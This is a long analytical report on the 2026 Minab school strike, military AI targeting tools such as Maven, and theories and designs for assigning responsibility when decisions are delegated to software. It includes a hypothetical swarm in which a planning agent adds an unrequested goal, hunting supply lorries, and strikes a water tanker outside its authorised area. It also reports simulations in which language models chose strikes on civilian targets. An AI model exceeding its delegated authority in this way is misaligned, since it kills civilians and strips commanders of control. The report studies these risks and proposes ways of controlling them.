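American officials had been developing targets in Iran for years, so the rate of a thousand strikes in a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not show how long anyone had to check a target. The number of old entries that staff re-examined before the war would be more useful, but the Pentagon has not released it. According to a Washington Post report summarised in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, hundreds of new locations were added to the potential target lists in the last few weeks before the war. That would have left less time to check the old ones.

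A program can recognise a building correctly and still pass on a ten-year-old label that describes it as part of a naval base, so Maven's record at recognising objects is probably not relevant to the strike. In early tests, Maven identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy in snow was only 30 per cent.

### Facts, reports and gaps

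| Statement | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Explosions destroyed the school and killed more than 100 children | Video, satellite images, names of the dead | Established |
| An American missile hit it | Missile fragments, unnamed officials, a preliminary military assessment | Strongly supported, but not officially admitted |
| Planners used old data that treated the building as part of the base | Unnamed officials, in several outlets | Probable |
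| Commanders bypassed warnings that the data were old | Sources who spoke to CNN | Reported |
| Over-reliance on AI contributed | Bloomberg's account of the unpublished inquiry | Reported, with other sources disagreeing |
| Maven or a language model proposed the school as a target | No public evidence | Unknown |

The most specific allegation is that senior commanders bypassed alerts in critical databases warning that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, The New Arab's summary of CNN's reporting, places the alerts inside the Pentagon's target-development platform.

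If this is right, the technical safeguard worked and people overrode it. How much they are to blame depends partly on how common the alerts were. If most of the first day's targets had alerts, a commander had little reason to single out this building but a very good reason to delay all the strikes on the list.

The accounts of AI's role conflict less than they seem to. Semafor's sources blame humans, not AI, while DeCamp, citing Bloomberg, writes that the internal report found flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI. An officer who assumes that a site is a valid target because it appears in Maven has both relied too much on AI and made a human mistake. These accounts do not establish that the software itself malfunctioned.

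### From the data to the president

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplies much of the American data on foreign bases. The New York Times found that the agency had historically concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, so Iran's navy was not among its top priorities. After a notable strike, the DIA would normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence as the third stage of a damage assessment. The first two stages of the Minab assessment took less than a week and pointed to American responsibility, but by early July nobody had ordered the third.

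A US official told CNN that the independent inquiry replaced this review because agencies involved in the strike should not be examining it. That concern is reasonable when the DIA's data may be at fault. But replacing the review also meant that American forces kept bombing Iran for months without the analysis that might have exposed similar errors.

An official told AP that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but the finding did not reach the staff who develop targets. The person to look for is therefore whoever should have passed the finding on or corrected the shared database.

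Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to a September 2026 report in Outlook India. That defence is weak while the evidence remains secret. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more candid, saying in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web. If a supplier cannot find out how a customer used its product, it can hardly correct the product, let alone answer for the result.

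Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon in February over safeguards it wanted in its contract, which Il Sole 24 Ore says concerned mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon rejected them, designated the company a supply chain risk and signed a contract with OpenAI instead. Such safeguards would probably not have prevented a strike that people planned and approved.

**The targeting cell.** On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. The defence secretary's office had referred similar questions to Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East. Centcom declined to comment because of the pending investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Service members involved in the strike have answered investigators' questions, but only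 in private. CNN's sources say Centcom then restricted the interviews to a handful of officers.

The Pentagon has not identified the commander who approved the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said in March that AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". In July about two dozen Democratic senators wrote to Cooper and to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, demanding an unclassified account of what went wrong.

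Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I but accepts a duty to take such precautions, so a breach could make it responsible as a state. Convicting the commander of a war crime would be much harder, unless prosecutors could show that he or she knew of a serious risk to civilians. Command responsibility could apply only if a subordinate had committed a crime.

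In March, when asked about the strike, Hegseth said "we never target civilians". In late June he said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". Around the same time, President Donald Trump said he had not read it and did not think the United States was responsible. In July Trump accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but suggested without evidence that images of missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated.

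Hegseth also has to answer for his earlier decision to sharply reduce the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office that Congress had ordered the Pentagon to create. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told AP that the cuts stopped its work on updating the "no-strike list" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Bryant also said that people in the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date. The problem therefore existed before Hegseth's cuts.

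### An inquiry the public has not seen

The formal inquiry began in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. An official told NPR that investigators would interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026). The Pentagon assigned the inquiry to a general from outside Centcom, whom it has not named.

The general submitted findings to Centcom in April. An official said the delay since then arose because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. This is plausible, but it does not explain why the Pentagon could not publish what it already knew. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report a further demand from Congress on 13 July.

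In September Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth. One article linked the Minab strike to Hegseth's treatment of civilian-protection rules. On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the elections of 3 November, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months. The report was still unreleased on 26 November, according to O'Connor.

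The hearing in Washington on 16 September could not settle who was responsible for the strike. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses: two from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, and three from research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon, Palantir or an AI company. The hearing was about military AI in general, and witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

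Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. A moratorium would address the pace of strikes, but a planner working without AI from the same outdated database could still have chosen the school.

### The Kabul strike of 2021

A drone strike in Afghanistan is a rough test of how much of the problem comes from AI. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal, a Hellfire missile hit a car in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at the airport. The strike team watched the car for about eight hours and believed its driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. It is not publicly known whether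 Maven played any part, although the American military had used it in targeting since at least 2019, according to Just Security.

Within minutes of the strike, military analysts reported possible civilian deaths, according to documents that The New York Times later obtained through a lawsuit. The Pentagon nevertheless defended the strike until 17 September, when General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Centcom, admitted it had been a mistake.

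The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reported in November 2021 that he had found no violation of the law, including the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication. Among other measures, he proposed a "red team" to challenge the assumption that a target is hostile. He left discipline to commanders. McKenzie and the head of Special Operations Command then recommended changes to procedure but no punishments. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their advice in December, and nobody was disciplined.

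The causes Said named were human, so an American strike can kill ten civilians and leave nobody punished even when the published findings do not blame software. In both cases people held a false belief about a target, and contradictory information did not change the decision. The command that oversaw each strike also had a large say in what followed. McKenzie advised on discipline for a strike by forces under his own command, and Centcom has held the Minab findings since April.

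The Minab strike is harder to excuse than the Kabul strike in one respect, because the team in Kabul thought it had to stop an imminent bombing, whereas the school had stood in the same place for about a decade. The United States accepted blame for the Kabul strike after 19 days, but after nearly nine months it had still not done so for Minab. According to Bloomberg, military personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, so software does not explain the delay.

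AI probably made accountability harder in two ways. An inquiry into the Kabul strike could focus on one team and one car, while the school was one of more than 1,000 targets in a day, chosen from data that many offices had handled over the years. AI's part in a decision may also leave no usable record. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether anyone had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. The accountability problem therefore seems mostly to predate AI, but an army makes it worse when it cannot reconstruct its own decisions.

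### What American policy required

The Pentagon's main rule on human judgement is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last revised in January 2023. Designers must ensure that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. People who authorise or operate the weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

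The directive does not require a human to approve every shot or define "appropriate". More importantly, it covers weapons but not the software that helps people choose targets. A guided missile sent to a place that people have selected is at most a semi-autonomous weapon. The Minab strike could therefore have complied with the directive's rule on weapon design even if nobody had looked at a recent photograph of the building. The duty to check came from the law of war and ordinary targeting procedure.

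Members of Congress want to close part of this gap. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Several senators have also introduced bills. Just Security finds that nearly all of them require some form of human control but leave open how much time, information and independence an operator needs for that control to work.

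### Maven in Europe

European officers use Maven too. In March 2025 NATO's Communications and Information Agency bought a version called Maven Smart System NATO for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's military operations. NATO described the purchase as one of its fastest, taking six months from stating the requirement to acquiring the system. The system's intended uses include combining intelligence, targeting and planning.

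Much less is known about accountability. In its announcement, NATO did not say who is responsible for errors, who keeps the logs or whether Palantir must assist an inquiry, and the contract is not public. NATO's principles call for clear human responsibility and traceability, but they do not specify where a national prosecutor could find the records.

Suppose a NATO headquarters uses Maven to plan an attack on a naval base, and an outdated entry leads a Belgian aircraft to destroy a school beside it. The entry may have come from an American agency, a NATO body bought the software, and the commander who approved the target may be German. Belgium could be responsible for what its aircraft did, yet its investigators might need permission from NATO and Washington to learn whether the software had displayed a warning. The EU's AI Act would not help them, because it exempts military systems.

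The Minab strike also shows how the two European approaches to responsibility differ. The European Defence Agency's white paper would let a ministry designate an organisation as the responsible party. That organisation could easily be Centcom, and the families would still have no explanation. The European Parliament's requirement that the responsible party be an identifiable human being is more useful, but only if someone outside the chain of command can obtain the name.

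Europeans cannot count on American policy to supply these safeguards. ICDS points to a presidential memorandum that calls for faster military adoption of the most advanced AI, and argues that European allies need to be able to use AI in defence without the United States. That will take years, but in the meantime they can ask for more safeguards in the system they have already bought, such as showing when each target was last checked and requiring a signature from any officer who overrides a warning. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for civilian-protection features in AI tools, "so they don't get them".

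## The argument that delegation can leave nobody responsible

After the strikes on Kabul and Minab, the public waited in vain for anyone to be punished or named, but the American military could in principle have found out who decided what. Some philosophers go further and argue that once armed forces delegate decisions to machines, an investigator could know every fact about a killing and still find nobody whom it would be fair to blame. They call this a responsibility gap.

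### Machines that their makers cannot predict

Matthias (2004) introduced the idea in *The responsibility gap*, using civilian examples. He starts from the widely held view that people are responsible for a result only if they had enough control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and were free to act differently. This condition works well for ordinary machines. The manufacturer's instructions describe what the machine will do, and whoever switches it on takes over control and responsibility. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

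A machine that keeps learning while in use does not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross and uses those records to choose its route. The rover drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to do so, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover relied on what it had recorded on Mars. Systems that learn by trial and error have to make some errors, so an error does not prove that the programming was bad. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, so law and moral practice must deal with the gap in responsibility.

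His argument is weaker for a model that engineers freeze before delivery, although the European Defence Agency's working group expected armies to change some models overnight. He also dismisses statistics too quickly. In a footnote he writes that a figure such as 97 per cent of lifts running almost perfectly does not help to settle who is responsible, because it is no guarantee against errors. But people often deserve blame for risks they know only as statistics, as drunk drivers do even though they cannot predict which journey will end in a crash.

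*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) shows how such statistics could work for military AI. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises with three language models as decision-makers. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. Newer models have replaced both, but the method still applies. Anyone who had seen these figures would have known which model was more dangerous, even though nobody could have predicted a particular strike. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk, and an official can answer for that choice.

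### Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has not mistaken them for anyone else. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument that nobody can fairly face one here has five steps:

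1. In a just war, it must be possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths, above all those of civilians. An army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why.
2. The programmers are not to blame unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. The more autonomous it is, the less they can predict or control it, just as parents do not control children who have left home.
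3. The commander is not to blame either. A commander answers for artillery shells that land off target, but shells do not choose their targets. If the weapon does, the commander had no control over the choice.
4. Nobody can blame the machine, because blame makes sense only where punishment does, and punishment requires a being that can suffer.
5. Since nobody is left, it is unethical to use such weapons in war.

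Sparrow accepts that an army could hold the commander responsible for everything an autonomous weapon does, but it would then risk punishing an officer for something he or she could not control. He therefore argues that these weapons are unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

He did not apply this argument to the weapons of 2007, which he considered close enough to artillery. He also accepted that human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expected faster combat and jammed radio links to remove people from the decision. The drone in the European Defence Agency's annex, which finishes its attack alone when it loses the signal, fits that prediction.

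More importantly for Lavender and Maven, Sparrow saw that a version of the problem remains even when a human approves the attack. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer labels other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot has no time to check the labels and shoots at whatever the screen marks as hostile. If a label is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is to blame, and any inquiry has to consider whoever is responsible for the label.

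### Who can fairly take the blame

Sparrow's fourth step is the hardest to dispute. If engineers built a machine that could suffer as people do, sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier. In 2017 the European Parliament proposed a form of legal personhood for robots, which might help victims to obtain compensation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, warn that such schemes can draw attention away from the people at fault. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that a software agent may go on operating after its owner has died or while its owner hides behind shell companies. This makes legal personhood more tempting in civilian life than in a regular army, where a weapon always has commanders.

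The second step of Sparrow's argument undermines the third. Sparrow writes that if a weapon's makers disclose its limits, those who send it into battle anyway assume responsibility. A commander who uses the weapon after reading the warning has therefore accepted the risk. Sparrow can avoid this conclusion only by insisting that a weapon with ends of its own differs from one that is merely unreliable.

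To make that difference plausible, he compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act for themselves but are too young to bear full responsibility. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda, is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. Giving weapons to those who lack the competence to use them is negligent, much like handing a learner the car keys and staying at home.

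Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), likewise sees the dilemmas of AI in war as an old problem made worse. Long-range artillery and strategic bombing had already distanced those who use force from those who suffer it, and Filler argues that AI accelerates this trend without changing the basic morality of war. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hold that a trained commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system can be culpable if the system unlawfully kills civilians.

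There is no good answer to this reply where the weapon is badly tested and the commander knows it.

 

Blaming the commander for taking a risk has limits, because the blame depends on how large the risk was. If two commanders release the same badly tested weapon and only one of them kills a family, both are equally to blame because they took the same risk, which the family's relatives are unlikely to accept. If engineers tested the weapon thoroughly and the risk was tiny, the commander may deserve no blame.

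Delay gives commanders another excuse. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a gap in responsibility that opens when a commander authorises an attack well before it happens and can then deny knowing what the system would do. A fast system may also cause harm without warning. Delay is often a poor excuse, because the commander usually chose it. For example, a commander who releases drones for six hours has chosen not to know what they will attack during that time.

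### Deaths without a culprit

Simpson and Müller also question whether every wrongful death needs a culprit. They compare weapons to bridges. If a bridge collapses under an overloaded lorry, the driver is to blame, and if it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is. But if it collapses because of rainfall expected only once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because a stronger bridge would have used money needed elsewhere.

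An autonomous weapon could likewise have a tolerated rate of error, for instance one civilian attacked for every 100 combatants. Public authorities would have to set and enforce a standard, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the weapon only within its limits. Anyone who failed to do so would be to blame. Some civilians might still die even if everyone did their part, and nobody would be to blame for those deaths.

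Simpson and Müller attach two conditions. The weapon must expose the other side's civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as is technically feasible. Similarly, a dam may collapse, but the villagers below it are still better off with it if floods would have been more dangerous without it.

This is a good answer to Sparrow's first step. He accepts that accidents happen in war, and objects only to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible. But the conditions are hard to meet, because they concern the total risk to civilians and not the accuracy of each strike. Suppose analysts choose 100 targets a month and get one in ten wrong, while software chooses 1,000 and gets one in 20 wrong. The software has half the error rate, but it causes 50 wrong strikes a month instead of ten. Neither Israel nor the United States has published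 the comparison needed to show that its targeting software meets these conditions.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also raise the problem of who decides what is feasible. If engineers do, they may honestly conclude that they did all anyone could expect. Courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions in medical negligence cases, partly because those opinions may reflect the profession's interests. Defence ministries and their suppliers have similar interests.

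### When small decisions combine

Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by pointing to the chain of command. A military hierarchy already divides responsibility between levels and limits what each level may do. If a weapon operates within that hierarchy, Schulzke argues, responsibility belongs to its creators and to the civilian and military superiors who directed its use. This works well for a single weapon, because an inquiry can ask who built, approved and deployed it, and each person's share of responsibility may be large enough to matter.

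It works less well when many offices each make a small change to a targeting system. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, 40 of them wrongly, and reviewers catch nine errors in ten. Four wrong strikes follow. Then four offices each change something:

- One lets its satellite images get older, which raises the error rate by half.
- Another lowers the score needed to list a target, which raises it by half again.
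- A third shortens the reviews, so that reviewers catch only seven errors in ten.
- A fourth doubles the number of nominations.

Each change on its own would add between two and eight wrong strikes, and these separate increases add up to 16. Together, the changes raise the number from four to 54, because their effects multiply. Nobody knowingly accepted 54 wrong strikes, so it is hard to blame anyone for accepting that risk. Dividing the blame among the offices doesn't help much either, since 34 of the 50 additional strikes come from the combination of changes rather than from any one office's change.

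Responsibility depends partly on what the offices know about one another. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) uses a formal model in which three factories each choose a lake for their waste and together cause harm. It is hardest to make any one of them responsible if they choose at the same time, without knowing what the others will do. If they choose in turn, a single factory is sometimes responsible, but some sequences still leave nobody responsible. In the targeting example, if the fourth office knows about the other three changes, it knows that its own change adds 27 wrong strikes, not four, so it can no longer plead that the change was small.

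Someone above all four offices could also have asked for the total, and is to blame for not asking. In a national army, then, someone in the chain of command can usually be held responsible, provided that the offices report their figures up the chain. In a coalition, the four offices may belong to different states, and there may be no commander with authority over all of them.

Software can also replace people in the chain. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) accepts that hierarchy eases the problem in human organisations, but finds no equivalent where software agents delegate tasks to one another. The coordinating agent has little access to the other agents' reasoning, and those agents lack the wider context. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), people who approve something on another's behalf become responsible by default, but an agent's approval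 makes nobody responsible unless someone has designed the system to assign responsibility. People also delegate at a pace that reviewers can follow. Schulzke's answer therefore depends on having enough people in the chain.

### Blame, liability and explanation

Much of the disagreement arises because writers use "responsibility" to mean several things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which is the duty to prevent harm. They treat legal liability mostly as part of culpability, but the table lists it separately because a party can owe compensation without deserving blame. The table applies these distinctions to the captain who shot down a family's light aircraft after jamming had cut off two radars.

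| Gap | What may be missing | Does naming a responsible party close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | A person who did wrong and has no good excuse | No |
| Legal liability | Someone who must pay compensation or face punishment | For compensation, if the law gives the designation that effect; not for punishment |
| Moral accountability | A person involved who can explain his or her own reasons | No, if the captain cannot tell why the software classified the aircraft as hostile |
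| Public accountability | An official who must explain the decision to the public | Partly, if that official has the records and a duty to disclose them |
| Active responsibility | Someone able and motivated to prevent the error | Partly, if the person is in post beforehand and can stop the system |

Holding an organisation responsible instead of a person has different effects in each row. A ministry can pay the relatives and publish an explanation, perhaps better than any officer could, but only the person who pressed the button can explain why he or she did it.

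*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that someone of high rank should agree in advance to answer for what a machine does, in return for the prestige of the office. This role is close to the European Defence Agency's designated responsible party, except that a person must fill it. Such an agreement can create a duty to explain, apologise or resign, but it cannot make an officer guilty of a killing he or she could neither foresee nor prevent. A soldier under orders also may not be free to refuse the role.

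The same idea works better if it separates answerability from blame. Anyone who delegates a task gives up some control over it, so a theory that makes control a condition of all responsibility will always produce a gap. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener uses the term "strict moral answerability", which resembles strict liability in law, where a party may have to pay without having been careless. A commander can then owe the relatives an answer without deserving punishment. That seems right, and it greatly weakens Sparrow's dilemma, because requiring an innocent officer to explain is far less unfair than imprisoning one.

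### The moral crumple zone

Institutions under pressure to hold someone responsible for an accident may choose whoever was closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology, despite having had little control over it.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission reported that the equipment would have kept the accident minor if people had not failed. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank that stayed full. Managers had also ignored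 repeated trouble with the filters whose blockage started the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but argues that they were working with wrong information that others had given them.

The captain in the air-defence case could easily end up in this position, as could an intelligence officer with 20 seconds to approve a name. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of technologies for managing crises, argues that the responsibility gap arises because AI spreads a decision across design, data, training, testing and use, so that nobody at any single stage deserves the blame. But the person who approved the strike is the most visible of those involved.

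In Gaza, Kabul and Minab, however, impunity has been more common than scapegoating. One reason may be that the operators' superiors have little to gain from a trial in which the defence would ask who set the rules. *A Moral Bind?*, a 2023 article on autonomous weapons, argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to institutional realities such as commanders' incentives.

Impunity and scapegoating call for opposite remedies. An army that worries about impunity will want to hold someone responsible for every strike, and the operator is usually the easiest person to identify. But protecting operators from becoming scapegoats, as the European Defence Agency's group recommended for drones that hit friendly troops, may leave nobody accountable. A single incident can also involve both dangers. The air force could punish the captain and end its inquiry, while the engineers and officials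 who let the software keep classifying aircraft without two of its radars go on to approve the next version.

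## Proposals for tracing delegated decisions to a person

If an air force blamed the captain for shooting down the light aircraft, it would at least be blaming someone who had made a decision. With AI agents, an armed force can kill people without any human having defined the options. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that receives a goal, plans how to reach it, acts through other software or machines, and checks the results. It can also split a task and pass the parts to other agents.

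### When no human frames the decision

People had to tell older targeting software in advance what to look for. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes how agents remove that step. A commander might say that a hostage is on one of several lorries and ask which one. The agent could search all the sensor data, find that three cameras had picked up a patch of blue like the hostage's clothing, and name a lorry, without anyone having told it to look for blue.

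Davidovic attributes the military appeal of AI agents to four features. They take the initiative, for instance by sending another drone when the first one's pictures are poor. They interpret unstructured material such as radio transcripts and patrol reports. They break a goal into sub-goals and reorder these when the situation changes. They also keep a memory, so they can favour a sensor that worked well in similar terrain. The same features leave the person who approves an attack much less to judge, because the software has already decided what to look for, which sources to trust and when the evidence is good enough. Davidovic concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use some of these agents in lethal operations for the foreseeable future, but rejects a ban as unrealistic.

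It is unclear how far armed forces use language models to direct military operations. The American company Anduril makes Lattice, a battle-management system that can direct drones, but no public evidence shows that it runs on a language model. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, however, calls for agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. A few days later, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

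In 1996, long before today's AI agents, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in computing, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) lists as the problem of many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that agents may make the usual mechanisms of accountability inapplicable, however hard an organisation tries. The study draws on earlier literature and 27 expert interviews, and includes 20 questions for checking whether a particular deployment has this problem. A ministry could usefully ask them before buying a system.

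### The water tanker

Suppose a brigade is defending a town against rockets. Its commander, a colonel, tells a planning agent in plain language to stop the launchers in a strip of farmland from firing for the next four hours. The written order allows attacks only on rocket launchers inside the strip. A captain launches a swarm of 12 armed drones, which coordinate with one another, and supervises them on a screen.

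Launchers need reloading, so the planning agent, without being asked, adds a sub-goal of finding the lorries that supply them. It passes this to a search agent, which sends a drone after a lorry leaving the strip. Jamming then cuts the captain's link. The search agent labels the lorry "part of launcher group" and passes it to an attack agent, and the drone destroys it two kilometres outside the strip. The lorry is a water tanker, and the strike kills a farmer and his son.

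In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises. The "tracking" condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the humans in charge. The "tracing" condition requires that investigators be able to follow the behaviour back to a person who understood the system and could influence it.

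The strike fails the tracking condition because the swarm did not respond to the colonel's good reasons for limiting the targets. Whether it passes the tracing condition depends on what the colonel knew. If the army told the colonel that the planning agent generates its own sub-goals, the strike can be traced to the colonel. If it did not, investigators would have to look higher up, among those who approved the software.

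### Meaningful human command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would treat the planning agent much as an army treats a junior officer. They consider meaningful human control the wrong goal for autonomous machines. In Australian military doctrine, control is a commander's authority over part of what subordinates do. Command is broader and includes responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. If a person has to supervise a machine directly, the army loses much of the speed it bought the machine for, and the person loses control when the enemy jams the link.

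One alternative extends mission command, NATO's approach to delegation, to machines. The commander states the purpose, the general method, the desired result and the acceptable risk. The machine acts on its own within those bounds, and the force adds controls on its design, testing, deployment and operation. After a bad strike, investigators would therefore ask whether the commander had set sensible bounds and whether the controls had enforced them.

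Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, proposed that a commander specify in advance what the machine may do in a range of situations. The idea borrows from the documents in which patients set out what treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves.

Devitt's version would have protected the farmer better. A clever subordinate told to stop the rockets may think of supply lorries too, and commanders praise lieutenants for that sort of initiative. A directive written in advance could have covered what a drone should do when a vehicle leaves the strip. The farmer would be alive if the colonel had written "let it go" and the software had followed the instruction.

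The comparison with a junior officer is also the idea's main weakness. Hepworth and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Bunker, tabulate how well the principles of mission command fit machines. In their table, mutual trust does not fit at all, while shared understanding, the commander's intent, orders and initiative fit only in part. Mission command works because a lieutenant shares the army's understanding of what an order implies and can be court-martialled for ignoring it, but neither is true of a planning agent.

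Hepworth and colleagues reply that a commander can have confidence in a machine's behaviour without mutual trust. They add that a weapon is always deployed through a chain of human decisions, so a chain of responsibility always exists. That argument holds for the decision to launch the swarm but is less convincing for the decision to hunt lorries, which no human made.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* proposes that humans should control the purpose of a mission, its boundaries and any morally significant classification, though they need not control every movement of a drone. Deciding that a lorry belongs to a "launcher group" is such a classification. Under this condition, the planning agent would have had to bring its new sub-goal to the colonel, who would have either refused it or become answerable for it.

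### Authority that narrows at each step

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, would build the limits into the software. Their design, published in November 2026, covers AI agents in general and has a section on defence. For the swarm, it would work as follows:

1. The army enters the planning agent in a registry that is independent of it. The entry ties the agent to the defence ministry as the responsible legal person.
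2. An electronic document attached to the entry names an Accountable Officer, here the colonel, and records the scope of the authority delegated. If another officer takes over, the change counts only once the record shows it.
3. When the planning agent creates a search agent or an attack agent, the new agent receives its own credential, which cannot contain more authority than its parent has.
4. Before each act, a checking program compares the act with the order. It allows the act, blocks it or refers it to a named officer, and records the result.

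The third step matters most for the tanker. If *A*₀ is everything the colonel authorised, and *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃ are the authority of the planning, search and attack agents, then *A*₃ ⊆ *A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ ⊆ *A*₀, so authority can shrink along the chain but never grow. The planning agent could still propose looking for lorries, but no agent below it could obtain permission to attack one, because the colonel authorised attacks only on launchers inside the strip.

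The army would load these limits onto a chip in each drone before launch, so jamming would not remove them. The drone's authority would lapse at the edge of the strip or after four hours. A recall order would stop the drone only once the signal reached it. For especially sensitive attacks, the army could require two or more officers to approve separately.

An unlawful strike could still happen. If the search agent labelled a tanker inside the strip as a launcher, the attack would pass every check, because the program compares the label with the order but cannot verify the label. Blycha and colleagues accept that the commander and the legal officer must still judge whether a target is military and whether civilian harm would be excessive. Someone could also create an agent outside the approved software. Registered systems would reject it because it would have no credential, but the limits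 would not apply to it.

If a drone carried out a strike that its order did not cover, investigators could use the records to see who had delegated what, which version of the order applied and which data the drone had used. According to *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, such records can make commanders more accountable than they were before AI, because human decisions in war have always been opaque and software can log the options it rejected. In *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an American government commission called for similar records so that a military tribunal could reconstruct an attack that broke the law of war.

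But a record can be complete even if no one thought about its contents. If the swarm makes 1,800 requests in four hours and the program refers one in ten to the captain, the captain has 180 decisions to make, one every 80 seconds. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a similar situation in which commanders have 90 seconds to act on a recommendation they cannot fully audit, and must answer for the result.

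Blycha and colleagues concede that their system would record an approval given without thought but would not prevent it. They reply that the law holds people to what they sign. That is fair to a company director who can take a contract home to read, but much less fair to a captain under fire, who could easily become the scapegoat. The record gives the captain some protection, because a log of 180 approvals at 80-second intervals is also evidence against whoever set that pace.

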